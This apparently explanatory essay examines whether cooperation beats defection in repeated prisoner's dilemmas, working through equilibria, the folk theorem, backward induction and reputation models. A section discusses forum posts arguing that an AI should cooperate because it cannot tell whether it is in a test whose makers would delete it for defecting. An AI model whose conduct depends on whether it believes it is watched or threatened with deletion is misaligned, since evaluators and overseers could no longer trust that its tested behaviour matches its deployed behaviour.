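# Does cooperation beat defection in repeated games under lasting uncertainty, and what does the answer show about AI systems?

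## What does the claim say, and what game is it about?

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most studied games in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each of its two players either cooperates or defects. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. People often say that cooperation beats defection if the same two players meet repeatedly and neither can ever be sure of the other.

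The prisoner's dilemma has been studied as a repeated game from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can confess and send the other to jail, to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

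Researchers claim only that a conditional cooperator (a player who cooperates as long as the other does and answers defection with defection) can outperform defection in repeated play, against particular rivals and under particular conditions. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) presents one such player, the Bayesian Reciprocator, a program that estimates from other players' behaviour what they want, believe and plan, and cooperates on that basis. In a simulated evolutionary contest, it outcompeted older strategies, each of them a fixed rule that a simple machine could follow. It also sustained cooperation in a wider range of settings than earlier methods, including settings where moves sometimes go wrong.

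A bolder form of the claim appears in online discussion of AI. *The Simulation Gambit*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent "will conclude that cooperation dominates defection", since it can never rule out that it is inside a test whose makers would delete it for defecting. A longer post under the same title says "Under all scenarios, cooperation dominates". LessWrong rejected both automatically, under a rule against text that language models wrote or heavily assisted. Mental Maths Mentor (2026), the pen name of an independent researcher and mathematics educator in Sydney, made the same argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A Neglected Alignment Strategy*. This form names no rival strategies, and it uses "dominates", which has an exact meaning in game theory.

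### One round

Game theorists write the game as a table of payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player wants each outcome. The table below uses the familiar values 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation, which is 5 here. Two cooperators each get R, the reward, which is 3, and two defectors each get P, the punishment, which is 1. A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the sucker's payoff, which is 0. Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma.

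If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second, so the row player doesn't need to predict the column player's choice. The column player faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

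A dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative against everything the other player might do, and sometimes better. Defection in a single round meets a stricter standard, because it does better than cooperation whatever the other player does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see this. Uncertainty about the other player, even complete ignorance of its wishes, intelligence and honesty, therefore doesn't change the case for defecting in one round.

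Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium of the single round. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players defect, a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. If both cooperate, a player who switches to defection gets 5 instead of 3, and if only one cooperates, that player can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting.

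The payoffs need not stand for selfish aims, because the dilemma comes from the order of the numbers, whatever the players value. Two aid agencies that care only about the people they each serve can face the same table if undercutting the other to win a grant always helps an agency's own clients more than restraint would.

When payoffs add up over many rounds, their sizes matter as well as their order. Theorists therefore usually require R to be at least as large as the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and that average is 2.5. Without this condition, two players could do better by alternating who defects and who cooperates than by both cooperating every round.

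### Repetition and strategies

Players can repeat the game a fixed number of times that both know in advance, forever, or for an indefinite time. Most current work assumes an indefinite time, with a fixed probability, called the continuation probability and written δ, that each round is followed by another. If δ is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. The chance of reaching a hundredth round is about 3 in 100,000, but another round is always possible, so the players never know that a round is the last. The game approaches a single round as δ falls towards 0 and an endless game as δ rises towards 1.

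The same number, δ, can also stand for a player's patience. Suppose the game is certain to go on, but a player values each round at nine tenths of the round before. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, or 30 in total. That is also the expected total when payoffs keep their full value and the game has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each round. Writers call δ "the shadow of the future". Some use it to explain why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities, and why they tip better in a local restaurant than in one far from home.

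In a repeated game, a strategy is a plan that gives a move for every course play could take. Two rounds allow 32 plans, since each plan needs an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible results of the first round. Three rounds allow more than two million. Nobody can examine them all, and most of the discussion is about a handful of them.

Always defect means defecting in every round, whatever has happened, and always cooperate means cooperating in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. The mathematician John Nash had already described grim trigger in his comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both conditional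 cooperators, but they respond differently to a single defection. If the other player defects in round two and cooperates from then on, tit-for-tat defects in round three and returns to cooperation in round four, while grim trigger defects from round three on.

Here are five rounds of tit-for-tat against always defect.

| Round | Tit-for-tat plays | Always defect plays | Payoff to tit-for-tat | Payoff to always defect |
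|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 9 |

The entire five-point gap comes from the first round. Two tit-for-tat players who meet for five rounds cooperate throughout and get 15 points each, while two players who always defect get 5 each.

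### Four meanings of "cooperation wins"

The strongest version of the claim is that some cooperative strategy is best against every opponent. This is what "cooperation dominates" literally means, with dominance applied to whole strategies instead of single moves. The strategy would have to do at least as well as any alternative against tit-for-tat, always defect, always cooperate and every other strategy.

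A more modest claim is that cooperation is part of an equilibrium. Two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium if neither can gain by switching plans while the other keeps using it. This doesn't show how well grim trigger does against other plans, or explain how the players came to expect it of each other. A repeated game can also have many equilibria. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium too, because either would lose by cooperating alone.

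"Wins" can also mean, in the everyday sense, having the highest average score in a given field of opponents. The result then depends on who is in the field. For example, four players might each play five rounds against each of the others. With three tit-for-tat players and one who always defects, each tit-for-tat player totals 34 and the defector 27. With two of each, all four total 23. With one tit-for-tat player and three defectors, the tit-for-tat player totals 12 and each defector 19. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no strategy has the highest score in every group of competitors.

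Finally, cooperation may be stable or favoured in an evolving population. Players with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves, so a strategy's success changes the mix of opponents it faces in later generations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. It is favoured if it tends to spread, perhaps from a small beginning. A stable strategy may not be favoured, because it may have no way of becoming common in the first place. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report a result of this evolutionary kind.

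### Five things a player may not know

"Uncertainty", like "wins", can mean several things. A player may be unsure of the other's type, meaning its payoffs or its fixed habits. The other player might not want the payoff of 5 for defecting on a cooperator, or it might be a machine that can only play tit-for-tat. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and colleagues analysed a game in which a rational player thinks the other might be such a tit-for-tat player.

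A player who knows the other's payoffs may still not know which strategy the other will use. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one player may choose grim trigger and another may choose always defect. Laboratory work on repeated games has found that cooperation depends heavily on this uncertainty and on what players believe about each other's plans, and that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium is not enough. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) cites that finding as its reason for giving AI agents a prompt with a specific plan, which was to cooperate and to answer exploitation with three rounds of retaliation and forgiveness. The prompt gave the agents a definite cooperative target and reduced their doubt about what to expect, without changing the payoffs.

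Players can also be uncertain about what the other player did. Errors in carrying out a move or in observing one are called noise, and both kinds can look like an unexpected defection. When a player defects by mistake, both players know what was played, but when a player misreads cooperation as defection, the two have different records of the same game.

Players may also not know whether they will meet again, or for what stakes. A player who knows that δ is 0.9 doesn't know whether there will be another round, but can use that probability to calculate expected payoffs. In real relationships, people seldom know even δ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a regular customer. A realistic model might have the chance of another sale fall over the years, but under the standard assumptions both would know the whole series of probabilities from the first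 day. The payoffs can also change, so that after ninety-nine rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the hundredth might offer 5,000 for defecting.

The last kind is doubt about whether the situation is a test. The other player may not matter, because someone outside the game may be watching and able to reward or punish the player afterwards. The player's final payoffs would then differ from those in the table. An AI system can be in this position when its developer is evaluating it, and *The Simulation Gambit* extends the argument to the possibility that the AI's entire world is a simulation.

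### What "irreducible" adds

Uncertainty is irreducible when no amount of observation removes it. Players can resolve much of their initial uncertainty by watching each other play. If there is no noise, for example, a player who defects in the first round is not using tit-for-tat. Other questions stay open for longer. While both players keep cooperating, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate produce the same moves, so more rounds of cooperation won't distinguish them. A player could find out by defecting once, but if the other uses grim trigger, that ends all future cooperation. A plan to cooperate for fifty rounds and then defect cannot be detected from play before round fifty-one.

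Observation reduces some kinds of uncertainty more than others. Over many rounds, a player may learn how often messages go astray but still not know whether a particular defection was a mistake. The player may also estimate δ well, but whether there will be a next round remains a matter of chance until that round begins. Uncertainty about the other player's type usually shrinks as the record of play grows, unless a player of one type has a reason to imitate another.

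Uncertainty is irreducible if it can never be resolved, however small it is. A one-in-a-million doubt is irreducible if no evidence could ever remove it, while a 50% doubt that the next round will resolve is not. A claim about cooperation under irreducible uncertainty therefore also needs to state how large the uncertainty is, as a probability.

The posts assert that a very capable AI could not verify whether it is in a test or simulation. The longer version of *The Simulation Gambit* allows that this uncertainty might not last, since an AI that probed its surroundings for a long time and found no sign of a simulation might lower its estimate of the chance that it is in one. It lists the claim that the uncertainty is "permanently unresolvable" as one of several possible replies.

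## Is cooperation ever the best choice whatever the other player does?

No cooperative strategy is best against every opponent, however long a repeated prisoner's dilemma is likely to last. The simplest counterexample is an opponent who always defects. Nothing a player does will change that opponent's moves, so the player scores 1 in each round they defect and 0 in each round they cooperate.

Cooperation is also not the best choice against an opponent who always cooperates. That opponent never retaliates, so a player gets 5 a round by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Cooperation can be the better choice only if the other player's later moves depend on one's own.

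The table below gives each row strategy's expected total against three opponents when δ is 0.9, which makes a payoff of 1 every round worth 10.

| | Against always defect | Against grim trigger | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| **Grim trigger** | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Always defect gets 14 against grim trigger because it gets 5 in the first round and then 1 in each of an expected nine further rounds. Tit-for-tat would have the same scores as grim trigger against all three opponents. No strategy in the table has the highest score against every opponent.

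In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) used the comparison in the first two columns to prove that if δ is high enough, no strategy is best whatever the other player does. The best reply to always defect is never to cooperate, while the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect. He contrasted this with chess, where a master can safely assume that the opponent will make the most damaging move. A player who assumes the same in a repeated prisoner's dilemma will defect and bring on endless punishment that cooperation might have avoided.

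The condition on δ matters because defection is best against every player if the game is likely to end soon. Cooperating in a round earns at least 1 point less than defecting. At most, it could raise the player's payoff from 1 to 5 in every later round, a gain of 4 points each time. If δ is below 0.2, the expected number of later rounds, δ/(1−δ), is less than a quarter, so the expected gain is less than 1 point and can't make up for the loss.

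Above 0.2, always defecting is no longer the best choice whatever the other player does. An opponent might defect in the first round, then cooperate forever if the player cooperated in that round and defect forever if not. Cooperating in the first round loses 1, which is worth accepting against this opponent but not against one who always defects. The player can't tell the two opponents apart until that round is over, so cooperation isn't the best choice against every opponent either.

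### When cooperation can be an equilibrium

The more modest claim, that cooperation can be part of an equilibrium, is true if δ is high enough. Suppose both players use grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. A player who goes on cooperating expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1−δ). A player who defects gets 5 now. The other player will then defect forever, so the best the defector can do is to keep defecting for 1 a round, which makes a total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

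3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. For any payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). With these payoffs, a player who defects gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in every later round, so defecting brings no net gain if the players expect at least one more round. They expect exactly one more when δ is 1/2.

Endless defection is also the harshest punishment available, because a player can always get at least 1 a round by defecting. If it can't deter a defection, no other punishment can. So below 1/2, no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round.

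Against tit-for-tat, sustaining cooperation requires a higher δ because a defector can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round. A player can defect, cooperate during the round of retaliation, and then defect again. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1−δ²). Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if 3(1+δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3. The general condition is δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S).

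Axelrod showed that a player trying to exploit tit-for-tat need only consider alternating between defection and cooperation or defecting every time. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the other player's last one, so the best way to exploit it is to repeat a sequence of at most two moves. The thresholds for the two plans are 1/2 and 2/3, so tit-for-tat is in equilibrium with itself if δ is at least 2/3.

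At δ = 0.6, for example, a player facing tit-for-tat expects 7.5 from cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and about 7.8 from alternating between the two, so alternating is narrowly best. A player facing grim trigger at the same δ should cooperate, because grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. At δ = 0.9, the three totals against tit-for-tat are 30, 14 and 26.3, and cooperation is clearly best.

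A fall in δ can end cooperation between players who have dealt fairly for years. Axelrod quotes a description of what happens when a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy. Its best customers start refusing to pay and complain of poor quality or late delivery, because they no longer expect to need its goodwill.

A player may also be unwilling to carry out the punishment. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating at δ = 0.9 and one of them defects once. If the victim retaliates as tit-for-tat requires, the two fall into alternating defections, and the victim expects 26.3 from that point on. Letting the defection pass would restore cooperation and raise that to 30. The equilibrium therefore depends on a threat that the victim would prefer not to carry out. Grim trigger doesn't have this problem, because once both players expect endless defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.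 Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if the players' plans remain in equilibrium after every possible course of play, including those that would never occur if the players followed their plans.

### The folk theorem

Cooperation is only one of many outcomes that patient players can sustain in a repeated game. The general result is called the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong form of it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, for players who value the future almost as much as the present.

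Their theorem concerns average payoffs per round, which are totals multiplied by 1−δ. It uses each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest thing the other player can do is defect, and the best response is to defect too, so the minimax payoff is 1.

Some pairs of average payoffs can be reached by mixing the four outcomes in the payoff table and give each player more than the minimax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, for each such pair in a two-player game, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those averages if δ is close enough to 1. They assumed that the players can coordinate on a public random event, such as a coin toss that both see. They also assumed at first that each player can observe any randomizing plan the other uses, but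 later showed that observing past moves is enough. The theorem changes when players can misread moves.

In the strategies the proof describes, both players follow the agreed pattern until someone departs from it. They then hold each other to the minimax payoff for a set number of rounds and return to the pattern, and any departure during the punishment starts it again. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is mutual defection. Patient players don't need to make it permanent, as grim trigger does. At δ = 0.9, two rounds are enough to protect full cooperation, because a defector gains 2 points but loses 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42. One round would be too few, because the defector would lose only 1.8.

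The same reasoning can support very unequal arrangements. Suppose the column player cooperates in every round, while the row player cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. At δ = 0.9, the row player expects a total of about 39.5 and the column player about 15.8. This arrangement is an equilibrium, even though the column player would get 30 from full cooperation. Defecting in the first round would give the column player only 5 + 9 = 14, and waiting until the second round to defect would also be worse than continuing to cooperate.

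Mutual defection gives each player exactly 1, which is on the edge of the range that the folk theorem covers, but its stability doesn't depend on the theorem. Axelrod proved that always defecting is stable against any single newcomer at every value of δ. More patience adds equilibria without removing defection, so the folk theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation over defection, or a fair bargain over an unfair one.

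### A known last round

Players lose this reason to cooperate if they know when the game will end. In a game of exactly 100 rounds, both players defect in round 100, as they would in a single-round game, because there are no later rounds to affect. Both can foresee this in round 99, and since nothing they do then will change the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Fudenberg and Maskin note that with a fixed, finite number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

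Each player then gets 100 points instead of the 300 that full cooperation would have given them. Cooperation would fail in the same way in a game of a million rounds.

Even here, defecting in every round is not a dominant strategy. Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last earns 302, while defecting throughout earns 104. Backward induction works only because each player expects the other to reason the same way about every remaining round, so a player who seriously doubts this cannot rely on it.

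Only some kinds of uncertainty about the ending can stop the unravelling. Suppose the game may stop after any round and both players know that it can't go beyond round 100. They will probably never reach round 100, but they know what they would do there, so the argument still works backward from that round. It also works if another round is always possible but becomes steadily less likely. For instance, the shopkeeper and the regular customer might both know that from some year on the chance of another sale will always be below 0.2. From then on defection is best whatever the other does, and the argument works backward from that year.

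Cooperation requires that the future matter enough to the players at every stage. Uncertainty about when the game will end can make it matter enough. A game that both players know will last forever works even better if they are patient, although it involves no such uncertainty.

### Betting on the other player's strategy

When δ is above 1/2, mutual grim trigger and mutual always defect are both equilibria. Both players prefer the first, but a player who chooses grim trigger and meets always defect loses a point. Each player therefore faces strategic uncertainty, because each has to guess what the other will do.

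At δ = 0.9, the choice between the two strategies looks like this, with the row player's expected total in each cell.

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Compared with always defect, grim trigger loses 1 point against a defector and gains 16 against a conditional cooperator. If p is the probability that the other player is a conditional cooperator, grim trigger has an expected total of 30p + 9(1−p), and always defect has 14p + 10(1−p). Grim trigger has the higher total when p is above 1/17, or about 6%. Above that threshold, a player should open with cooperation even if the other is very probably a defector.

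The bet is much less attractive in a shorter game. For these payoffs, the probability at which the two strategies break even is (1−δ)/(3δ−1).

| Continuation probability δ | Probability of a conditional cooperator needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

At δ = 0.5, cooperation is barely an equilibrium, because any doubt that the other player will play grim trigger makes defection the better choice. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger earns 7.5 against grim trigger and 1.5 against always defect, while always defect earns 6.5 and 2.5. Both strategies average 4.5, so a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play either one is indifferent between them.

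John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used this kind of comparison in their 1988 theory of how players choose between equilibria. In a symmetric game with two strategies, one equilibrium risk-dominates the other if its strategy is the better reply to a player who is equally likely to use either. That makes it the safer choice for someone with no idea what to expect. Despite the name, a risk-dominant strategy need not be the best reply to every opponent. Grim trigger risk-dominates always defect when δ is above 0.6, but it still earns less than always defect against a player who always defects.

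Economists had long treated cooperation as likely once it was an equilibrium, which here means from 0.5 upwards. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed a stricter test. They derived a critical value, δ*, from axioms (general conditions that a rule for choosing between equilibria should meet). This value is always above the usual threshold, and they reported that it predicted behaviour well in an experiment. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, reached the same value by measuring how risky a cooperative equilibrium is compared with the safe one in which everybody defects.

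With payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, δ* = (T−R+P−S)/(T−S) = 3/5. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, and write δ* as (g+l)/(1+g+l). Here g is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. The payoffs above give g = 1 and l = 1/2, so δ* is again 3/5.

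The two thresholds differ because only δ* depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. When both players are certain to use grim trigger, neither receives S, so it drops out of the equilibrium condition. But S matters a great deal to a player who isn't certain what the other will do. If S were −5 instead of 0, the equilibrium threshold would stay at 0.5, but δ* would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. In an earlier version of *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski argued that cooperation is often implausible for this reason even where it is an equilibrium. With the standard payoffs used here, this applies when δ is between 0.5 and 0.6.

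The economist Yves Breitmoser gave another reason to take δ* seriously. In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (2013), he showed that above this value there is an equilibrium that survives small disturbances to the payoffs and imperfect observation of moves. Under its strategy, which he called Semi-Grim, a player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and chooses at random after a round in which only one player cooperated.

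This does not prove that players will cooperate when δ is above δ*, or that they should not when it is below. The even chance is a convention for a player with no better estimate. At δ = 0.55, someone who is 80% sure of meeting a conditional cooperator should cooperate, and at δ = 0.9, someone who puts the chance at 3% should defect. The comparison also considers only two strategies. When δ is between 0.6 and 2/3, for instance, tit-for-tat passes the same test against always defect, but a player who knew the other was using tit-for-tat would still do better by alternating between defection and cooperation.

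Adding opponents who always cooperate changes the calculation more sharply. Suppose a player at δ = 0.9 thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or always cooperate. Cooperating throughout earns 30 in either case. Defecting throughout earns 14 against grim trigger and 50 against always cooperate, an average of 32. The player therefore does better on average by defecting, even though neither opponent would defect first. Cooperation is worthwhile when the other player is likely enough to retaliate, so confidence in the other's goodwill can weaken the case for it.

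The 6% figure is perhaps the best support in this theory for the idea that an uncertain player should cooperate, but the uncertainty itself makes cooperation less attractive. Cooperating is 16 points better than defecting if the player is sure of facing grim trigger, 7.5 points better at an even chance, and barely better at 6%. Cooperation is worth trying despite the doubt because the expected future is long. The loss from cooperating with a player who always defects is also small, because that player defects in the first round and a player using grim trigger then stops cooperating. The doubt is therefore brief, and this is not a case of irreducible uncertainty.

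### Private doubt about the payoffs

So far both players have known the payoffs and known that the other knows them. The economist Sylvain Chassang examined what happens when each has slightly different private information. Players in his games can also leave the relationship, unlike players in the games above. Axelrod assumed that they couldn't.

In one example, two business partners decide each year whether to stay or leave. The partnership's value varies from year to year, and each partner has a private, almost exact estimate of it. Staying after the other has left is costly.

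A partner whose estimate is bad enough will leave whatever the other does. A partner with a slightly better estimate might be willing to stay if the other stays, but the other may have seen a slightly worse figure and be about to leave, so this partner may leave too. A partner with a still better estimate must then consider that risk. The same reasoning applies to better and better estimates, until staying is valuable enough to justify the risk of being left alone. Partners may therefore leave in some years when both would have gained by staying.

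Game theorists call this kind of model a global game. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that, in a one-off game with two players and two choices, a little private information can reduce two equilibria to one, the risk-dominant equilibrium. A player at the borderline between staying and leaving thinks the other is about equally likely to be just above it or just below it. Here the players' own reasoning produces the even chance that looked like a convention in the grim-trigger bet.

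In *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*, Chassang (2010) found that when relationships continue over time, private information makes players second-guess each other and narrows the range of equilibria, but more than one can remain even as the players' information becomes arbitrarily precise. Whether cooperation survives depends heavily on the payoffs when one player cooperates and the other leaves, which is the same kind of risk that the sucker's payoff brings into δ*. Chassang's earlier doctoral thesis, *Essays on coordination, cooperation, and learning*, described how fear of miscoordination keeps players from the best outcomes they could have reached together with full information.

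## Does doubt about the other player's motives make cooperation pay?

A small doubt about the other player's motives can sustain cooperation even in a game with a known last round, where two players who were sure of each other's motives would defect from the start. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues proved this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), and their theorem is the strongest result in favour of the claim. They wanted to explain why people in laboratory experiments who knew how many rounds they would play often cooperated for much of the game, and earned more than the unravelling argument implies they would.

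In their main model, the column player thinks there is a small chance that the row player can only play tit-for-tat. The row player is almost certainly an ordinary player, who wants as many points as possible. If an ordinary row player ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not, the column player learns that the row player is ordinary, and both defect for the rest of the game. If the row player copies tit-for-tat instead, the column player can't tell the difference and has a reason to keep cooperating.

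### A worked example

The calculation is easier with grim trigger and with doubt on both sides. Suppose each player assigns probability p to the other being committed to grim trigger whatever the payoffs, and probability 1 − p to the other being ordinary. All rounds count equally, N rounds remain (including the current one), and nobody has defected yet. The derivation follows a proof by Fudenberg and Maskin.

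A player who defects now gets at most 5 in this round. Defecting also shows that the player is ordinary, since grim trigger never defects first. A grim-trigger opponent will defect from then on. An ordinary opponent will too, because neither player can expect a reward for cooperating in the last round, so both will defect then, and the same reasoning applies to the round before it, and so on back to the next round. The defector therefore gets 1 in each of the remaining N−1 rounds, for a total of at most N + 4.

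The alternative is to cooperate until the other player defects, and to defect after that. Against a grim-trigger player this earns 3 a round, or 3N. Against an ordinary player the worst case is an immediate defection, which leaves 0 for this round and 1 for each later one, or N−1. The chance of facing grim trigger is at least p, because a record without defections can't count against it. Cooperating is therefore better if

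3Np + (N−1)(1−p) > N + 4.

The left side multiplies out to N − 1 + 2Np + p, so the condition is

p(2N + 1) > 5.

At p = 0.1, 2N + 1 must be more than 50, which is true when N is at least 25, so nobody defects first while 25 or more rounds remain. In a game of 100 rounds, two ordinary players therefore cooperate for at least the first 76 and earn 228 points each from those rounds. Each can get at least 24 more points by defecting in the last 24 rounds, so each expects at least 252 points, compared with 100 if neither had any doubt.

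| Probability p of grim trigger | Rounds that must remain to rule out defecting first |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 25 |
| 1% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 |
| One in a million | 2,500,000 |

These numbers don't depend on the total length of the game, so a long enough game will consist almost entirely of cooperation, however small the doubt. In a game of 100 rounds, though, this calculation doesn't guarantee any cooperation when the doubt is 1%. Cooperation might still last longer than the table implies, because the calculation assumes that every ordinary opponent is about to defect.

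### Doubt on one side only

Kreps and colleagues' argument requires only the column player to be unsure of the other player's motives. They scaled the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, which turns the standard payoffs of 5 and 0 into 2 and −1/2. Let q be the column player's current probability that the row player is a tit-for-tat player, and let n be the number of rounds left.

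If the column player cooperated in the last round, they can keep cooperating until the row player defects, and then defect. This gives them an expected payoff of at least qn − 1/2. If the column player defected in the last round, they first face one round of retaliation, which lowers this minimum to q(n−1) − 1. An ordinary row player who copies tit-for-tat finishes at most 2.5 points behind the column player, so their expected payoff is at least q(n−1) − 3.5.

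If the column player has just cooperated, a row player who defects gets at most 2 in this round and nothing afterwards. A row player who copies tit-for-tat gets at least −1/2 in this round and at least q(n−2) − 3.5 afterwards, so copying is better if q(n−2) is more than 6. When the doubt q is 10%, an ordinary row player therefore copies tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain.

The column player might still defect now and then, but doing so lowers its score. A defection followed by a return to cooperation earns 5 and then 0 on the usual scale, while two rounds of cooperation earn 6. The column player can accept only a limited number of such losses, and the limit doesn't grow with the length of the game. If the players also avoid any equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another, neither defects while more than 63 rounds remain.

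Kreps and colleagues warned that their limits on defection are loose. For one set of payoffs, a column player who is certain of facing tit-for-tat should defect only in the last round, yet their formula allows defection in the last ten. They also found play near the end of the game too complicated to describe in full.

Cooperation lasts until near the end even if the column player knows that the row player is ordinary, as long as the row player isn't sure that the column player knows. The row player then copies tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the column player, who gains by pretending to be deceived. The same holds if the row player knows that the column player knows, but the column player isn't sure that the row player knows this. Cooperation until near the end fails only when the row player's ordinariness is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know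 it, and so on without end.

### Habits and motives

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are habits in these models. Doubt about what the other player wants from each round does less to make cooperation pay. Kreps and colleagues considered a player who enjoys mutual cooperation so much that they value defecting on a cooperator at less than the 3 they get when both cooperate. Such a player still prefers to defect against a defector.

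If only one of the two players might enjoy cooperation, cooperation fails. The other player, known to be ordinary, will defect in the last round. The player who enjoys cooperation foresees that and defects too, and by the same reasoning as before, both defect in every earlier round. If each thinks the other might enjoy cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. There is also one in which both defect throughout, because even two players who enjoy cooperating will defect if each expects the other to.

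### Why the suspected type matters

Doubt supports cooperation in the worked example because the suspected type rewards cooperation and punishes defection. If players suspect only a type that always cooperates, or only one that always defects, ordinary players defect from the first round, even though they are just as uncertain.

Fudenberg and Maskin proved a much more general result. For any pair of average payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an endless game, they showed how to design an unusual type of player, with a probability as small as one likes, so that a long enough finite game has an equilibrium with average payoffs close to that pair.

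Doubt about the row player's motives can sustain the lopsided arrangement described earlier, in which the column player always cooperates and the row player defects in every even round. Suppose the unusual type keeps to this pattern and defects forever once anybody departs from it. The column player is most tempted to depart in a round when the row player is due to cooperate. With N rounds remaining, departing earns the column player at most N + 4, as before. Staying earns at least 1.5N if the row player is the unusual type and at least N−1 if not. Staying is therefore better on average whenever p(N + 2) > 10, so with p = 0.1 the pattern holds while 99 or more rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the column player keeps cooperating for the first 902, earning an average of 1.5 a round while the row player earns 4.

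Slight doubt about the length of the game also allows many outcomes. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that if the number of rounds is almost, but not quite, common knowledge, cooperation becomes possible, and so does every other outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs.

Supporters of the reputation argument can reply that some types are more believable than others. Tit-for-tat is short, natural and familiar, while hardly anyone expects to meet a person committed to being exploited in every even round. Fudenberg and Maskin accept this kind of reasoning and suggest judging an equilibrium by the irrationality it requires. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* presents an evolutionary model in which the uncertainty that Kreps and colleagues assumed arises by itself. The supporters' reply seems fair when the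 players are people, but it makes the case for cooperation depend on which habits the players have good reason to expect, so uncertainty alone is not enough.

### What a patient player can secure

The models so far have a last round. Endless games have too many equilibria, and a reputation can rule some of them out. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) studied one long-lived player who faces a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once, after seeing all earlier play. Suppose the opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is committed to the move that player would most like to commit to. Then, as the long-lived player becomes more patient, the lower bound on their payoff in every equilibrium approaches what they would earn by binding themselves to that move.

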